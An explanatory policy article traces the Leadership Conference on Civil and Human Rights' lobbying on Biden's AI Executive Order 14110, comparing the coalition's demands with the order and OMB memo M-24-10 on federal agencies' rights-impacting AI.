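# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

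## The coalition and what it asked for before the order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad set of instructions to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a Washington coalition of more than 240 national organizations, praised the order the same day and said that only Congress could finish the work. The coalition has coordinated the lobbying for every major US civil rights law since 1957. Three months before the signing, it had told the White House in writing what it wanted such an order to contain.

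The coalition was founded in 1950. According to The Leadership Conference's *Strength in Coalition*, its founders were the labor leader A. Philip Randolph, whose union represented sleeping-car porters; Arnold Aronson, who helped lead a national Jewish advisory council; and Roy Wilkins of the NAACP. They handled the civil rights movement's work in Congress, and The Leadership Conference, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, still lobbies. Maya Wiley, its president and CEO, also heads its Education Fund, a research and education arm founded in 1969.

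### How a civil rights lobby came to work on AI

*Reflections on Civil Rights and Our AI Future*, The Leadership Conference's own history of its work on AI, traces that work to 2014, when the coalition and more than a dozen other groups published civil rights principles for "big data" because they thought the law had not kept up with the technology. A White House working group under President Obama cited those principles. Under President Trump the coalition was mostly on the defensive, and in 2019 it faced a proposed federal housing rule that would have limited landlords' liability when they relied on algorithms. It reissued the principles in 2020, and in July 2021 it joined other groups in sending the Biden White House memos on discrimination in lending, housing and hiring.

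By the summer of 2023, much of the public debate about AI concerned threats to human survival. In comments to the White House on a national AI strategy, The Leadership Conference called those threats speculative and said discrimination was already happening. It cited a review of more than 2 million mortgage applications that found approval algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. It also cited a scoring system in Los Angeles that gave white homeless people higher priority for housing than Black and Latino homeless people.

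The coalition had little faith in promises from companies. When leading AI firms made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July, Wiley welcomed them in The Leadership Conference's *AI Companies' Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023). But she added that past voluntary efforts had not protected consumers, and asked for federal legislation centered on civil rights.

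On September 7, 2023, the coalition created a permanent center for this work, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, as a joint project with the Education Fund (The Leadership Conference, *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*). The press release, *The Leadership Conference Education Fund Announces Its "Center for Civil Rights and Technology"* (2023), listed four tasks for the center: to press for civil rights in AI legislation and regulation, to publish research and teaching material, to form an advisory group, and to bring advocates together with technologists and companies. The advisory group followed in April 2024. Its members included leaders from the AFL-CIO, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance, the news site Axios reported in *Civil rights group taps AI advisory council* (2024).

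The best-known recruit was Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and society, who became senior advisor to Wiley. Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. She was the White House science office's deputy director for science and society when it came out, and had earlier been the office's acting director, according to MeriTalk's *White House Issues Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights*. At the center's launch, she argued that turning values into institutions and practices may be harder than building the technology.

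That described the coalition's own problem at the time. It was lobbying the White House to turn the document by Nelson, the coalition's own adviser, into binding policy, so when it judged the order, it was partly judging what the president had done with her work.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Kevin Richards, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *Executive Orders* (2021) that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. It generally governs what officials and agencies do, and affects private people indirectly. An order can still do a great deal within those limits. In 1948, President Truman used one to require equal treatment without regard to race in the armed forces.

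The president can also set requirements for private companies through government contracts, although these may not last. One example from Richards is a notice that federal contractors had to post, telling workers that they need not join a union. President George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. None of them needed a vote in Congress. An order becomes hard to remove only when Congress writes its terms into a statute, as it has done with some sanctions on Russia.

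For AI, this meant Biden could tell an agency to test an algorithm before using it, and could put similar conditions into contracts and grants. He could not write a new civil rights statute for private employers or landlords, and a successor could cancel anything he ordered.

### The AI Bill of Rights and the harm it addressed

The document at the center of the coalition's demands is a white paper. In the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), five principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, whether or not it uses machine learning:

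- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and not deploying it has to be a possible outcome.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Designers and users check for unequal results and reduce them, and independent evaluators report on how well they did.
- **Data privacy.** A system collects only the data it strictly needs, and people have a say in how others use it.
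- **Notice and explanation.** People know that an automated system is in use and why it produced the result it did.
- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People can opt out where appropriate and get a person to fix mistakes.

None of this was enforceable. Under the document's legal disclaimer, the principles were not US government policy, gave nobody a right to sue, and did not limit lawful government activity, explicitly including law enforcement, national security and intelligence.

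The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used "algorithmic discrimination" to mean cases in which an automated system contributes to a protected group being treated differently or faring worse without justification. One of its examples is a hiring tool that learned from the records of a company whose employees were mostly men. Because of the pattern in those records, the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", without being instructed to reject women.

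An older concept in US law, disparate impact, already covers much of this. It means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, applied the concept to algorithms in its May 2023 guidance, *Select Issues*. In the guidance's example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 of the white applicants advance (60 percent), compared with 12 of the Black applicants (30 percent). The second rate is half the first. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths suggests a substantial difference, so this test could be evidence of discrimination.

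The employer can still defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, but may lose even then if a less discriminatory test would work about as well. The EEOC warned that an employer can often be liable even if a vendor designed the software.

The AI Bill of Rights went further than this by asking developers to look for such gaps before anyone sold or used a system, including where existing law might not clearly forbid them.

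### The letter of August 3, 2023

The coalition's first big push that year was to shape guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, was preparing on the government's own use of AI. The guidance became the memo M-24-10 in 2024. On June 13, more than 60 groups used The Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence* to ask the White House to make the AI Bill of Rights binding through that guidance.

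In July the White House announced that it was also developing an executive order, and the coalition asked for more. Nine organizations signed The Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, which was dated August 3 and published the next day. Four were civil rights groups: the Leadership Conference, the NAACP, UnidosUS and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The other five were policy, consumer and research groups: the Center for American Progress, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Data & Society.

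The signatories' main demand was that the order make the AI Bill of Rights binding on every federal agency, contractor and grantee. They argued that the government's terms of purchase shape what companies build, because it is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. They spelled out what compliance with the discrimination principle would involve. Developers would use representative data and design for people with disabilities. Agencies and contractors would test for disparities before and during use, commission independent assessments written in plain language, and make clear who was responsible for oversight. The signatories wanted comparable requirements for the other four principles, with new regulations where needed.

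The Leadership Conference and its co-signers also wanted no exemption for any part of the government, including law enforcement and the national security agencies. They argued that biased systems in policing and the courts can do severe harm, especially to immigrants and communities of color, and that state, local and foreign governments would be watching what the federal government did. Local police forces that bought automated systems with federal grants would also have to comply under their proposal. This went further than asking Biden to make the AI Bill of Rights binding, because the existing text made allowances for police and security work that the coalition wanted removed.

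The signatories wanted agencies to have only 90 days to send the White House their plans and a year from the date of the order to carry them out in full. A new coordinating body, perhaps a White House council on AI, would supervise. To make agencies accountable to the public, the signatories proposed expanding the lists of AI uses that agencies already had to publish under a 2020 order by President Trump. Agencies would have to answer more questions in these lists and publish them in a form that ordinary people could use. The lists would also be used in an annual report on each agency's progress.

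On privacy, the signatories asked for data minimization, which means collecting no more personal information than a service needs, and for added limits on sensitive data. They modeled this on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from the previous Congress. They conceded that an order could have agencies and contractors adopt the standard at once, but that fulfilling the privacy principle for everyone would take a federal law.

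The coalition based all of this on a single rule, stated in its press release, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public*: the government should use no AI system "unless it is shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory." The agency that wants a system would have to prove this before anyone has been hurt. Taken literally, the rule is stricter than the AI Bill of Rights, which says that an organization that finds a disparity should try to reduce it, and should document a justification if it keeps using the system. The signatories probably meant to allow systems that had gone through that process, since they wanted agencies to follow the document's practices, but they did not say how much remaining disparity would be too much.

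### More than 60 groups, and why OMB guidance would not do

On September 5 all nine signatories wrote again with more than 50 others, including the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America, the Brennan Center for Justice and the National Disability Rights Network. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023), repeated the main demands and added the enforcement of antitrust law. The groups wrote that they "would not consider it sufficient" for the White House merely to include the principles in OMB's guidance, or to have agencies assess their tools under the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

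This was close to a reversal, since many of the same groups had asked for the OMB route in June. They gave little argument for the change beyond the need for effective accountability. The most likely explanation is that they changed tactics once an order was coming, asking for the president's signature on the principles themselves and leaving OMB to write the detailed instructions, the division of labor they had proposed in August. Representative Pramila Jayapal and other Democrats in Congress also urged Biden to use the order to turn the principles into federal policy, The Hill reported.

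### The case against binding principles

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, led the opposition. In an August 17 statement, *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), executive vice president Tom Quaadman argued that a mandate would put American companies at a disadvantage and raise legal and practical problems. He did not estimate the cost. His colleague Jordan Crenshaw told Axios that the White House had launched the AI Bill of Rights with an assurance that it would not be binding. The Chamber also thought the requirements were too burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance on how to implement them, which the coalition wanted OMB to provide.

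The Chamber had objected to the document from the start. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar on Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), it complained that the science office had made only one formal request for public information, on biometrics. The office had also held a year of panels, listening sessions and meetings, but nobody had consulted the public on a binding rule, so the complaint has some force against a plan to make the document compulsory. The Chamber also found the definition of an "automated system" far too broad and considered privacy a separate subject from AI.

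The Chamber wanted the NIST framework instead. In its *C_TEC Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), it argued that voluntary practices for particular uses could keep up with the technology, while regulations would quickly go out of date. The coalition was willing to require assessments under the framework, but would not accept them as a substitute for the five principles.

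The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's most serious objection concerned audits. It wrote in 2022 that there were no settled standards or metrics for auditing AI, so it saw no point in giving outside evaluators full access to a company's system. That doesn't follow, because an outsider with access can find a fault like the one in the hiring tool without any agreed standard. But the lack of standards does expose a gap in the coalition's rule that a system must be "shown" to be nondiscriminatory. The AI Bill of Rights listed things to measure but left the technical standards to be developed later for each sector. Even in hiring, where regulators had decades of practice, the EEOC was still using four-fifths as a rule of thumb. If Biden had adopted the coalition's rule word for word, someone would still have had to decide what counted as proof. Under the coalition's own plan, much of that work would have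 gone to OMB.

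## The order's civil rights directives and the statement of October 30, 2023

Biden left most of that work to OMB. The order he signed on the afternoon of October 30 does not make the AI Bill of Rights binding. He told OMB to write minimum safeguards for the government's own AI, drawing partly on that document, and he gave cabinet departments a long list of separate civil rights tasks. Some of those tasks are firm instructions with deadlines and others are closer to suggestions, so what the coalition had won depends a good deal on how each task is worded.

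### "Shall", "consider" and "encouraged"

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, lists eight guiding principles. The fourth requires AI policy to be consistent with equity and civil rights, and section 7 assigns officials and agencies tasks to carry it out. An official who "shall" do something is under an order from the president, usually with a deadline. An official who "shall consider" something can decide against it after considering it and still comply, and an agency that is "encouraged" to act has no obligation to do so.

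The order mostly uses its weakest wording for independent regulators, because its definition of an agency excludes them. These regulators, which are listed in the U.S. Code, include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Biden could direct the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), who sat in his cabinet, but he only made requests of these two regulators.

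Section 7.1 required the Attorney General to help other agencies enforce existing civil rights law in cases involving AI. The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. The Attorney General only had to consider training state and local investigators and prosecutors. TheGrio's *What Black Americans should know about Biden’s executive order on AI* (2023) makes this provision sound firmer than it is by describing the department as tasked with establishing best practices for investigating and prosecuting such cases.

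The order's main directive on policing gave the Attorney General 365 days to report to the president on how the criminal justice system uses AI, including in predictive policing, police surveillance, bail, sentencing, parole, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate and recommend best practices, including "appropriate use limits", but this directive did not require any police force to stop using a tool.

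Section 7.2, on public benefits, contains stronger instructions. Agencies had to use their civil rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in federal programs, though this duty did not cover their civil or criminal enforcement powers. The health secretary had 180 days to publish a plan on the automated systems that states and localities use to run the department's benefits. Its aims included telling recipients about these systems, checking regularly for unjust denials and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The agriculture secretary, whose department runs food assistance, had the same time to issue guidance for state and local offices. One purpose was to let programs audit the logic behind an individual decision, so that whoever heard an appeal could see how the system had reached it. These provisions follow the AI Bill of Rights quite closely.

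**Hiring, credit, housing and disability (section 7.3).** The labor secretary had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. Biden also encouraged the two independent regulators to consider using their powers, "as they deem appropriate", to make lenders and other regulated companies check their underwriting models for disparities, "where possible". The order qualified this request four times, even though some of the coalition's most striking evidence concerned mortgage algorithms that turned down Black applicants more often. He encouraged the Access Board, which writes federal accessibility standards, to advise on AI that analyzes people's gaze, gait or hand movements, because such systems may treat people with disabilities unequally.

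Housing has its own paragraph in section 7.3, and it is a good place to see what the order could do for one person.

### A tenant with a low screening score

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment. The landlord buys a report from a screening company, whose software combines her credit history, an old eviction case and a criminal record into one score. The score is low, and he turns her down.

The HUD secretary had 180 days, until late April 2024, to issue guidance on how tenant screening can violate the Fair Housing Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act or other federal laws. The guidance had to explain how using these kinds of records can lead to discriminatory outcomes. Biden encouraged the CFPB to issue guidance too. HUD's guidance could help the woman indirectly. A cautious landlord might read it and stop relying on the score alone, and her lawyer could cite it as HUD's view of the law.

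The order did not, however, change her legal rights. She would still have to win her case under a statute that already existed, for instance by showing that the landlord's use of the score does unjustified and disproportionate harm to a protected group. Under section 13(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person", so she cannot use it to sue the landlord for ignoring the guidance, or HUD for publishing it late. OMB's safeguards do not help her either, because the landlord is not a federal agency. Her legal position would have been somewhat better if similar software had cut off her food assistance, since the agriculture guidance had to identify when people can appeal such a decision to a human reviewer.

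Lisa Rice, who leads the National Fair Housing Alliance and attended the signing, spoke of people who had lost housing or paid too much for it because of biased algorithms. In the alliance's *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called the order a "bold step". For private tenants, though, the order offered only guidance on existing laws.

### The instructions to OMB

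The most forceful civil rights provision is outside section 7. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own AI, including "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect people's rights or safety. The order lists six, which it says derive from the AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework:

- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of the data;
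- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring and evaluating the system after deployment;
- offering human consideration and remedies when a decision made with AI goes against someone.

OMB also had to name specific uses of AI that it would presume to affect rights or safety, which would make it harder for an agency to declare its own system harmless. Each agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer, and compliance would be reported publicly.

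The order has two weaknesses. First, the six practices apply only "where appropriate", and the order leaves unclear whether an agency must switch off a system that fails them. In August the coalition had asked that agencies be barred from deploying such systems or required to stop using them. Second, for AI that agencies buy, the order calls for "recommendations" rather than requirements on applying the minimum practices and independently checking vendors' claims. OMB had 180 days after the guidance to develop an "initial means" of bringing contracts into line with it.

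### What Wiley praised and what she asked for

Wiley's statement appeared the same day in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*. She said the administration had taken the civil rights community's concerns seriously, and there is good evidence for this. TheGrio reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had met civil rights leaders about AI in July. At the signing, Biden said that civil rights leaders in the room had helped bring about the order's civil rights provisions (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). The order also contains several measures the August letter had requested, such as a White House council on AI.

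She also said the order gave "real consideration" to vulnerable groups, naming communities of color, women, people with disabilities, older adults and working people. The order addresses some of these groups more fully than others. It has a separate section on workers, which gave the labor secretary 180 days to write best practices for employers on matters such as job losses, pay and the collection of data about employees. A paragraph in section 7 covers people with disabilities but only encourages action. Section 7 does not name women or older adults, who are covered by its general language on discrimination and protected groups.

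Wiley said, as the August letter had, that the federal government is one of the largest buyers of AI. Purchasing is an odd thing to praise the order for, since section 10.1(b) makes only recommendations about it, after setting requirements on other matters.

Wiley cautioned that the order must not be "the only step". She wanted Congress to pass comprehensive civil rights legislation that would take account of "unintentional, group based harms", meaning disparate impact. The legislation would also ensure privacy, which the August signatories had conceded an order could not do for everyone. It would give the public meaningful ways to know that AI is safe to use. Biden required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results only with the government, and OMB's reporting rules would cover only agencies. Finally, the legislation would give all consumers "real protections",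 a phrase too general to test. Wiley did not name a bill, although the August letter had cited a specific one on privacy.

None of this criticized Biden, who said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act." His request was narrower, focusing on children's privacy, targeted advertising and limits on the personal data companies collect. The next day the White House (2023) published a collection of favorable comments on the order. It included Wiley's praise but left out her appeal to Congress, though it kept similar appeals from Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Suzan DelBene.

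### Had the White House "adopted" the AI Bill of Rights?

Wiley's claim that the White House had "already adopted the AI Bill of Rights" is inaccurate if read literally. The document was not government policy, as the disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* had stated, and in September Wiley's own organization was still asking Biden to make it policy. She described the order as the next step in putting the document's principles into practice inside the government.

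She may have meant only that the White House had endorsed the principles, which she described as "guiding". Arati Prabhakar, the director of the office that published them, similarly told TheGrio that the AI Bill of Rights and the order together were the values guiding all of the administration's work on AI. In that sense the claim is true, but it adds little, because the White House had written the document. The order mentions the AI Bill of Rights as an earlier step to build on and as one source of the practices that OMB would require, but does not adopt it.

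Nelson was more cautious in the same press release. She applauded the order's "careful attention to preserving our rights" and called it "a meaningful step", but said the coalition still had work to do with Congress before the document became "the architecture for federal regulation and oversight of AI." This implies that Biden had not yet adopted the document in the sense the coalition had been asking for.

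Nelson also appears in the White House collection, this time as a fellow of the Center for American Progress, the think tank whose letterhead was used for the September letter. She commended the administration for acting "within the full range of its authority". This is generous if it means that Biden had done all he could, because most of what the letters asked for concerned agencies, contracts and grants, where a president has considerable power without Congress.

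### The demands and the results

The table compares the main requests in the August and September letters with the text of the order.

| What the letters asked for | What Biden ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI Bill of Rights binding on every agency | OMB must require minimum practices, drawn partly from it, for AI that affects rights or safety | Partly met |
| Bind contractors | OMB must issue recommendations on purchased AI and later a means of aligning contracts; Labor must issue guidance on hiring | Partly met, in weak terms |
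| Bind grantees, including local police | HHS and Agriculture must address state and local benefit systems; no civil rights conditions on grants for AI | Not met |
| No exemption for law enforcement | OMB's practices cover federal police; the main task on criminal justice is a report | Partly met |
| No exemption for national security | OMB's guidance leaves out national security systems; a separate memorandum must cover them | Not met |
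| Agency plans in 90 days and full implementation in a year | OMB has 150 days to write guidance; no general deadline for implementation | Not met |
| A White House body to coordinate the work | A new White House AI Council | Met |
| Fuller public lists of AI uses, with annual progress reports | Yearly OMB instructions for the lists, with more on risks "as appropriate"; public reporting on compliance | Mostly met |
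| Data minimization by agencies | OMB must review the personal data agencies buy and seek comments on privacy assessments | Not met |

Section 10.1(b) has no general exemption for law enforcement, and the order's definition of an agency includes the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. OMB's minimum practices would therefore apply to the FBI's use of a facial recognition system that affected people's rights, but not to a city police department's use of the same software. The FBI's system would be exempt if it was part of a national security system.

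OMB's guidance does not cover national security systems. Biden gave his advisers 270 days to propose a separate memorandum on these systems, and it had to direct risk-management practices for uses that may affect the rights or safety of people in the United States. The coalition had opposed this kind of separate treatment, and the order does not require the memorandum's practices to match OMB's.

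Biden attached conditions to grants elsewhere in the order. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers obtain synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers who follow a federal screening framework. The Leadership Conference had proposed in August that Biden use funding conditions for police software too, but the order did not do so.

The September letter from the Center for American Progress, the coalition and their allies sets a stricter test than any single row of the table. The signatories had ruled out relying on OMB's guidance alone, and Biden came close to doing that. His order put presidential authority behind the guidance, which improved on leaving OMB to act alone, but it did not make the five principles binding in their own right. The order fell short of a standard the coalition had signed eight weeks earlier, and Wiley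 did not mention the shortfall.

As a result, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed a binding AI Bill of Rights in August, had less to object to. In the White House collection, its executive vice president Tom Quaadman welcomed the order's priorities on skilled workers, coordination within government and technical standards.

### What other groups said about the police

Wiley's statement also does not mention policing or national security, both of which the letters had emphasized. Other groups that had signed the letters did mention policing when they welcomed the order.

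The closest comparison is with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a coalition member that had signed both letters. It called the order a meaningful step and praised its safeguards in housing, labor, health care and government benefits, but said the order "does not sufficiently address harmful uses of AI by law enforcement agencies", citing the discriminatory use of facial recognition. Its president, Damon Hewitt, said that protections had to cover every part of life that AI affects, including policing. The White House quoted only his praise, as it had with Wiley.

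UnidosUS, which had also signed both letters, applauded the order's plan to develop best practices for criminal justice but urged legal bans on uses that violate rights. It wanted government and companies to stop using AI for mass surveillance and predictive profiling, and to use facial recognition only with a court order. It also asked for independent audits of public systems, with published results. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* called on Congress to write the order's principles into law and to prohibit certain kinds of biometric recognition. Both groups wanted limits that would apply even to systems that passed testing, which goes further than the coalition's rule that agencies should use only systems shown to be safe and nondiscriminatory.

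Not every civil rights group made policing its main concern. NAACP president Derrick Johnson, who attended the signing, called the order "just the beginning" in an NAACP (2023) statement and wanted its safeguards to apply to voting rights in particular. The Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) praised the use of existing civil rights powers against discriminatory AI. But The Soufan Center (2023), a security research organization, reported that the ACLU was also alarmed by weak safeguards on facial recognition in policing and immigration.

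Conservatives also attacked the order. The Washington Examiner reported that Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute told his followers it would require AI companies to address algorithmic discrimination. Section 7 contains no such requirement, since its instructions are for agencies. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal warned of race-based government benefits awarded without a human decision. However, the order's provisions on benefits call for human review of denials.

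Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group that had signed the September letter, gave the harshest assessment from the coalition's own side. Its campaigns director, Caitlin Seeley George, saw a "gaping hole" where limits on police AI should have been, and complained that the order mainly required agencies to write reports. She was right about state and local police, but she understated what the order did about federal police, because OMB's minimum practices would be mandatory for them. She also argued that "best practices" was the wrong goal for decisions such as sentencing, pretrial detention or hiring, because nobody should use automated decision-making for them at all.

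She also objected to the order as a whole. In the best case, she said, agencies would take every action the order allowed and put resources behind those actions. But they could also do the bare minimum, which would leave the order "toothless" and waste another year while people kept losing homes and jobs because of biased systems.

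## From the order to agency rules, November 2023 to January 2025

What the "bare minimum" would require depended mainly on OMB, because Biden had told it to write the minimum practices. OMB (2023) published a draft memo on November 1, two days after the signing, and took comments until December 5. It received 208 comments, according to its reply to the commenters, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed.

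OMB's authority came from Congress as well as from Biden. When one commenter doubted that OMB could force agencies to stop using a system, OMB pointed to two statutes in which Congress had told it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI: the AI in Government Act, passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, which followed in 2022. These statutes define an agency more broadly than the order does, so M-24-10 also bound independent regulators such as the CFPB in their own use of AI.

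*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls this kind of memo an "intermediate instrument". It has to be specific enough for OMB to check whether an agency has complied, but general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide. The paper traces the memo's safeguards to the AI Bill of Rights. Sorelle Friedler helped write that document and contributed to M-24-10, so she is partly assessing her own work.

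### How M-24-10 worked

OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to put the minimum practices in place. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted software that scores benefit claims and recommends which ones to deny. It would have had to go through these steps:

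1. **Classify the use.** AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization, and that decision significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It is safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed uses that it presumed to belong in these categories, and decisions on eligibility for government benefits were among them. The department's chief AI officer could take the software out of the category only after a written risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.
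2. **Assess it.** The department writes down what the software is for, its expected benefits and risks, and the quality of its data. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the department should not use it.
3. **Test it.** Testing has to resemble real use. If the vendor withholds the code, the department can feed the software test cases and study the results. An office that did not help develop the software then reviews the evidence.
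4. **Check for discrimination.** The department looks for data on protected groups, and for other data that could stand in for it, as a ZIP code can for race. It compares how well the software performs for different groups and reduces harmful disparities. If it cannot adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it has to stop using the software for decisions.
5. **Give notice and human review.** The department consults affected communities and tells veterans when the software has contributed to a denial. Where practicable, it lets them contest the result before a person or opt out of the software altogether.
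6. **Keep checking.** Staff monitor the software and review it at least once a year.

An agency that had not completed the required steps by the deadline had to stop using the system until it did. The order had left this unclear. OMB could, however, grant a single extension of up to a year. An agency's own chief AI officer could also waive a requirement by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

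The second ground for a waiver is broad, and the testing rules also give the agency a lot of discretion. The "independent" reviewer can be a colleague from another office. Young told agencies to look for "significant disparities" in measures such as accuracy, but set no numerical threshold. Software can be equally accurate for two groups and still reject one far more often, a gap the EEOC's four-fifths rule is meant to catch. A separate instruction to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" probably covers this case, though each agency would have to decide what that phrase meant.

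Federal police had to follow these steps for facial recognition, crime forecasting and license plate readers, all of which OMB presumed to be rights-impacting. But they did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used only for a criminal investigation, and they could delay notice while a case was active. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies and, as the order required, M-24-10 did not cover national security systems.

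### What the coalition asked OMB to change

The Leadership Conference (2023) and more than 30 other organizations filed their comments on the last day of the comment period. In much of the document, they praise the draft and ask OMB not to weaken it, particularly the requirement to consider disparate impact. They wrote that the draft put the principles of the AI Bill of Rights "into practice across agencies". In September, the coalition and many of the same groups had said that including those principles in OMB's guidance would not be enough. Defending the draft made sense by December because Biden had signed the order and other commenters were urging OMB to narrow the draft's definitions and allow more time.

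OMB kept most of the draft in the final text. It moved the deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024, and changed the presumption to cover AI that "significantly", rather than "meaningfully", influenced a decision. It made other parts stricter by removing "to the extent practicable" from the testing requirement and adding gunshot detection to the list of police uses.

The Leadership Conference's most detailed request concerned waivers. Under the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, although the chief AI officer had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly. The agency had to report it to OMB but not to the public. The coalition wanted waivers to expire and be published, with clearer limits on when officers could grant them and a right of appeal to another senior official. It also wanted agencies to consider less harmful alternatives first.

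OMB adopted the publication requirement. Agencies had to release a summary of each waiver and its justification, to the extent that law and government policy allowed, and certify every year that the waiver was still valid. Publication was probably the most useful item on the list, because outside groups cannot object to a waiver they don't know about. But waivers still had no expiry date, and the chief AI officer, who granted them, also did the yearly certification. The final memo did not add an appeal or a duty to consider alternatives, and it kept the same two grounds for a waiver.

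The coalition wanted the public to be able to ask agencies to classify a system as rights-impacting, since the people affected by a system are often the first to see the harm. OMB did not create a way to do this. The final memo does require agencies to consult affected communities, but only about AI already in that category, so the requirement does not help people who think an agency has misclassified a system.

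OMB also rejected the request to cover federal grants. It said the two statutes and the order were about agencies' own use of AI, and it only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant criteria. OMB's reading was reasonable, since Biden had not told it to attach such conditions to grants. But it left a large gap because, as the coalition had pointed out, state and local offices make most decisions on public benefits.

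**Due process in benefits.** The signatories argued that the draft's rules on notice and remedies fell below what the Constitution requires when the government makes decisions about public benefits. They asked for guidance to help agencies develop best practices for the programs they oversee. OMB answered that its practices supplemented existing law, so an agency could not use a waiver to escape a constitutional duty. It also clarified that agencies could build on their existing appeals processes. OMB was right about the law, but its answer did not raise the memo's own standard, and an official who followed only the memo could still give a claimant too little notice. OMB rejected more detailed requirements because it thought a single rule for notice would not suit such varied decisions.

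The coalition got part of what it wanted on disability access. It had asked for a requirement to consider how AI affects people with disabilities, for systems that meet accessibility standards, and for agencies to include disabled people in their AI teams. OMB responded with general language about bringing diverse perspectives, including those of people with disabilities, into AI governance. It also added two uses to the rights-impacting list: decisions on reasonable accommodation at work, and protective actions for disabled people. The minimum practices still contained no separate test for accessibility.

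The Leadership Conference also asked for guidance on "acceptable testing and tolerances", which agencies would need in order to judge whether a system was fair. The coalition's own August 2023 rule had left the same question open. OMB planned to have agencies share templates and technical resources through a council, but the final memo sets no tolerances.

### Wiley's statement and the rules on purchasing

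In The Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, published the day the final memo came out, Wiley welcomed the memo as "an important step" and was pleased that it reflected the civil rights community's priorities. She did not mention the requests OMB had turned down, including the one on grants.

Wiley said the guidance "extends existing civil rights protections". It did extend agencies' obligations, but Young noted that the memo created no rights for the public. If the software wrongly rejected a veteran's claim, the veteran could not sue over a skipped test unless some other law allowed it. Wiley said the coalition would monitor how agencies carried out the guidance and would work with Congress on commercial uses of AI. Unlike her October statement, this one mentioned the criminal-legal system, as one of the areas where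 policy should take account of AI's effects on people.

She also said, prematurely, that the guidance would help agencies hold the industry "more accountable in the procurement process". An agency had to stop using a purchased system that failed the minimum practices, but M-24-10 only recommended contract terms. Before the deadline, agencies could ask existing vendors to voluntarily supply documents or change their testing. An agency could therefore have a duty to test software without any contractual right to the information it needed.

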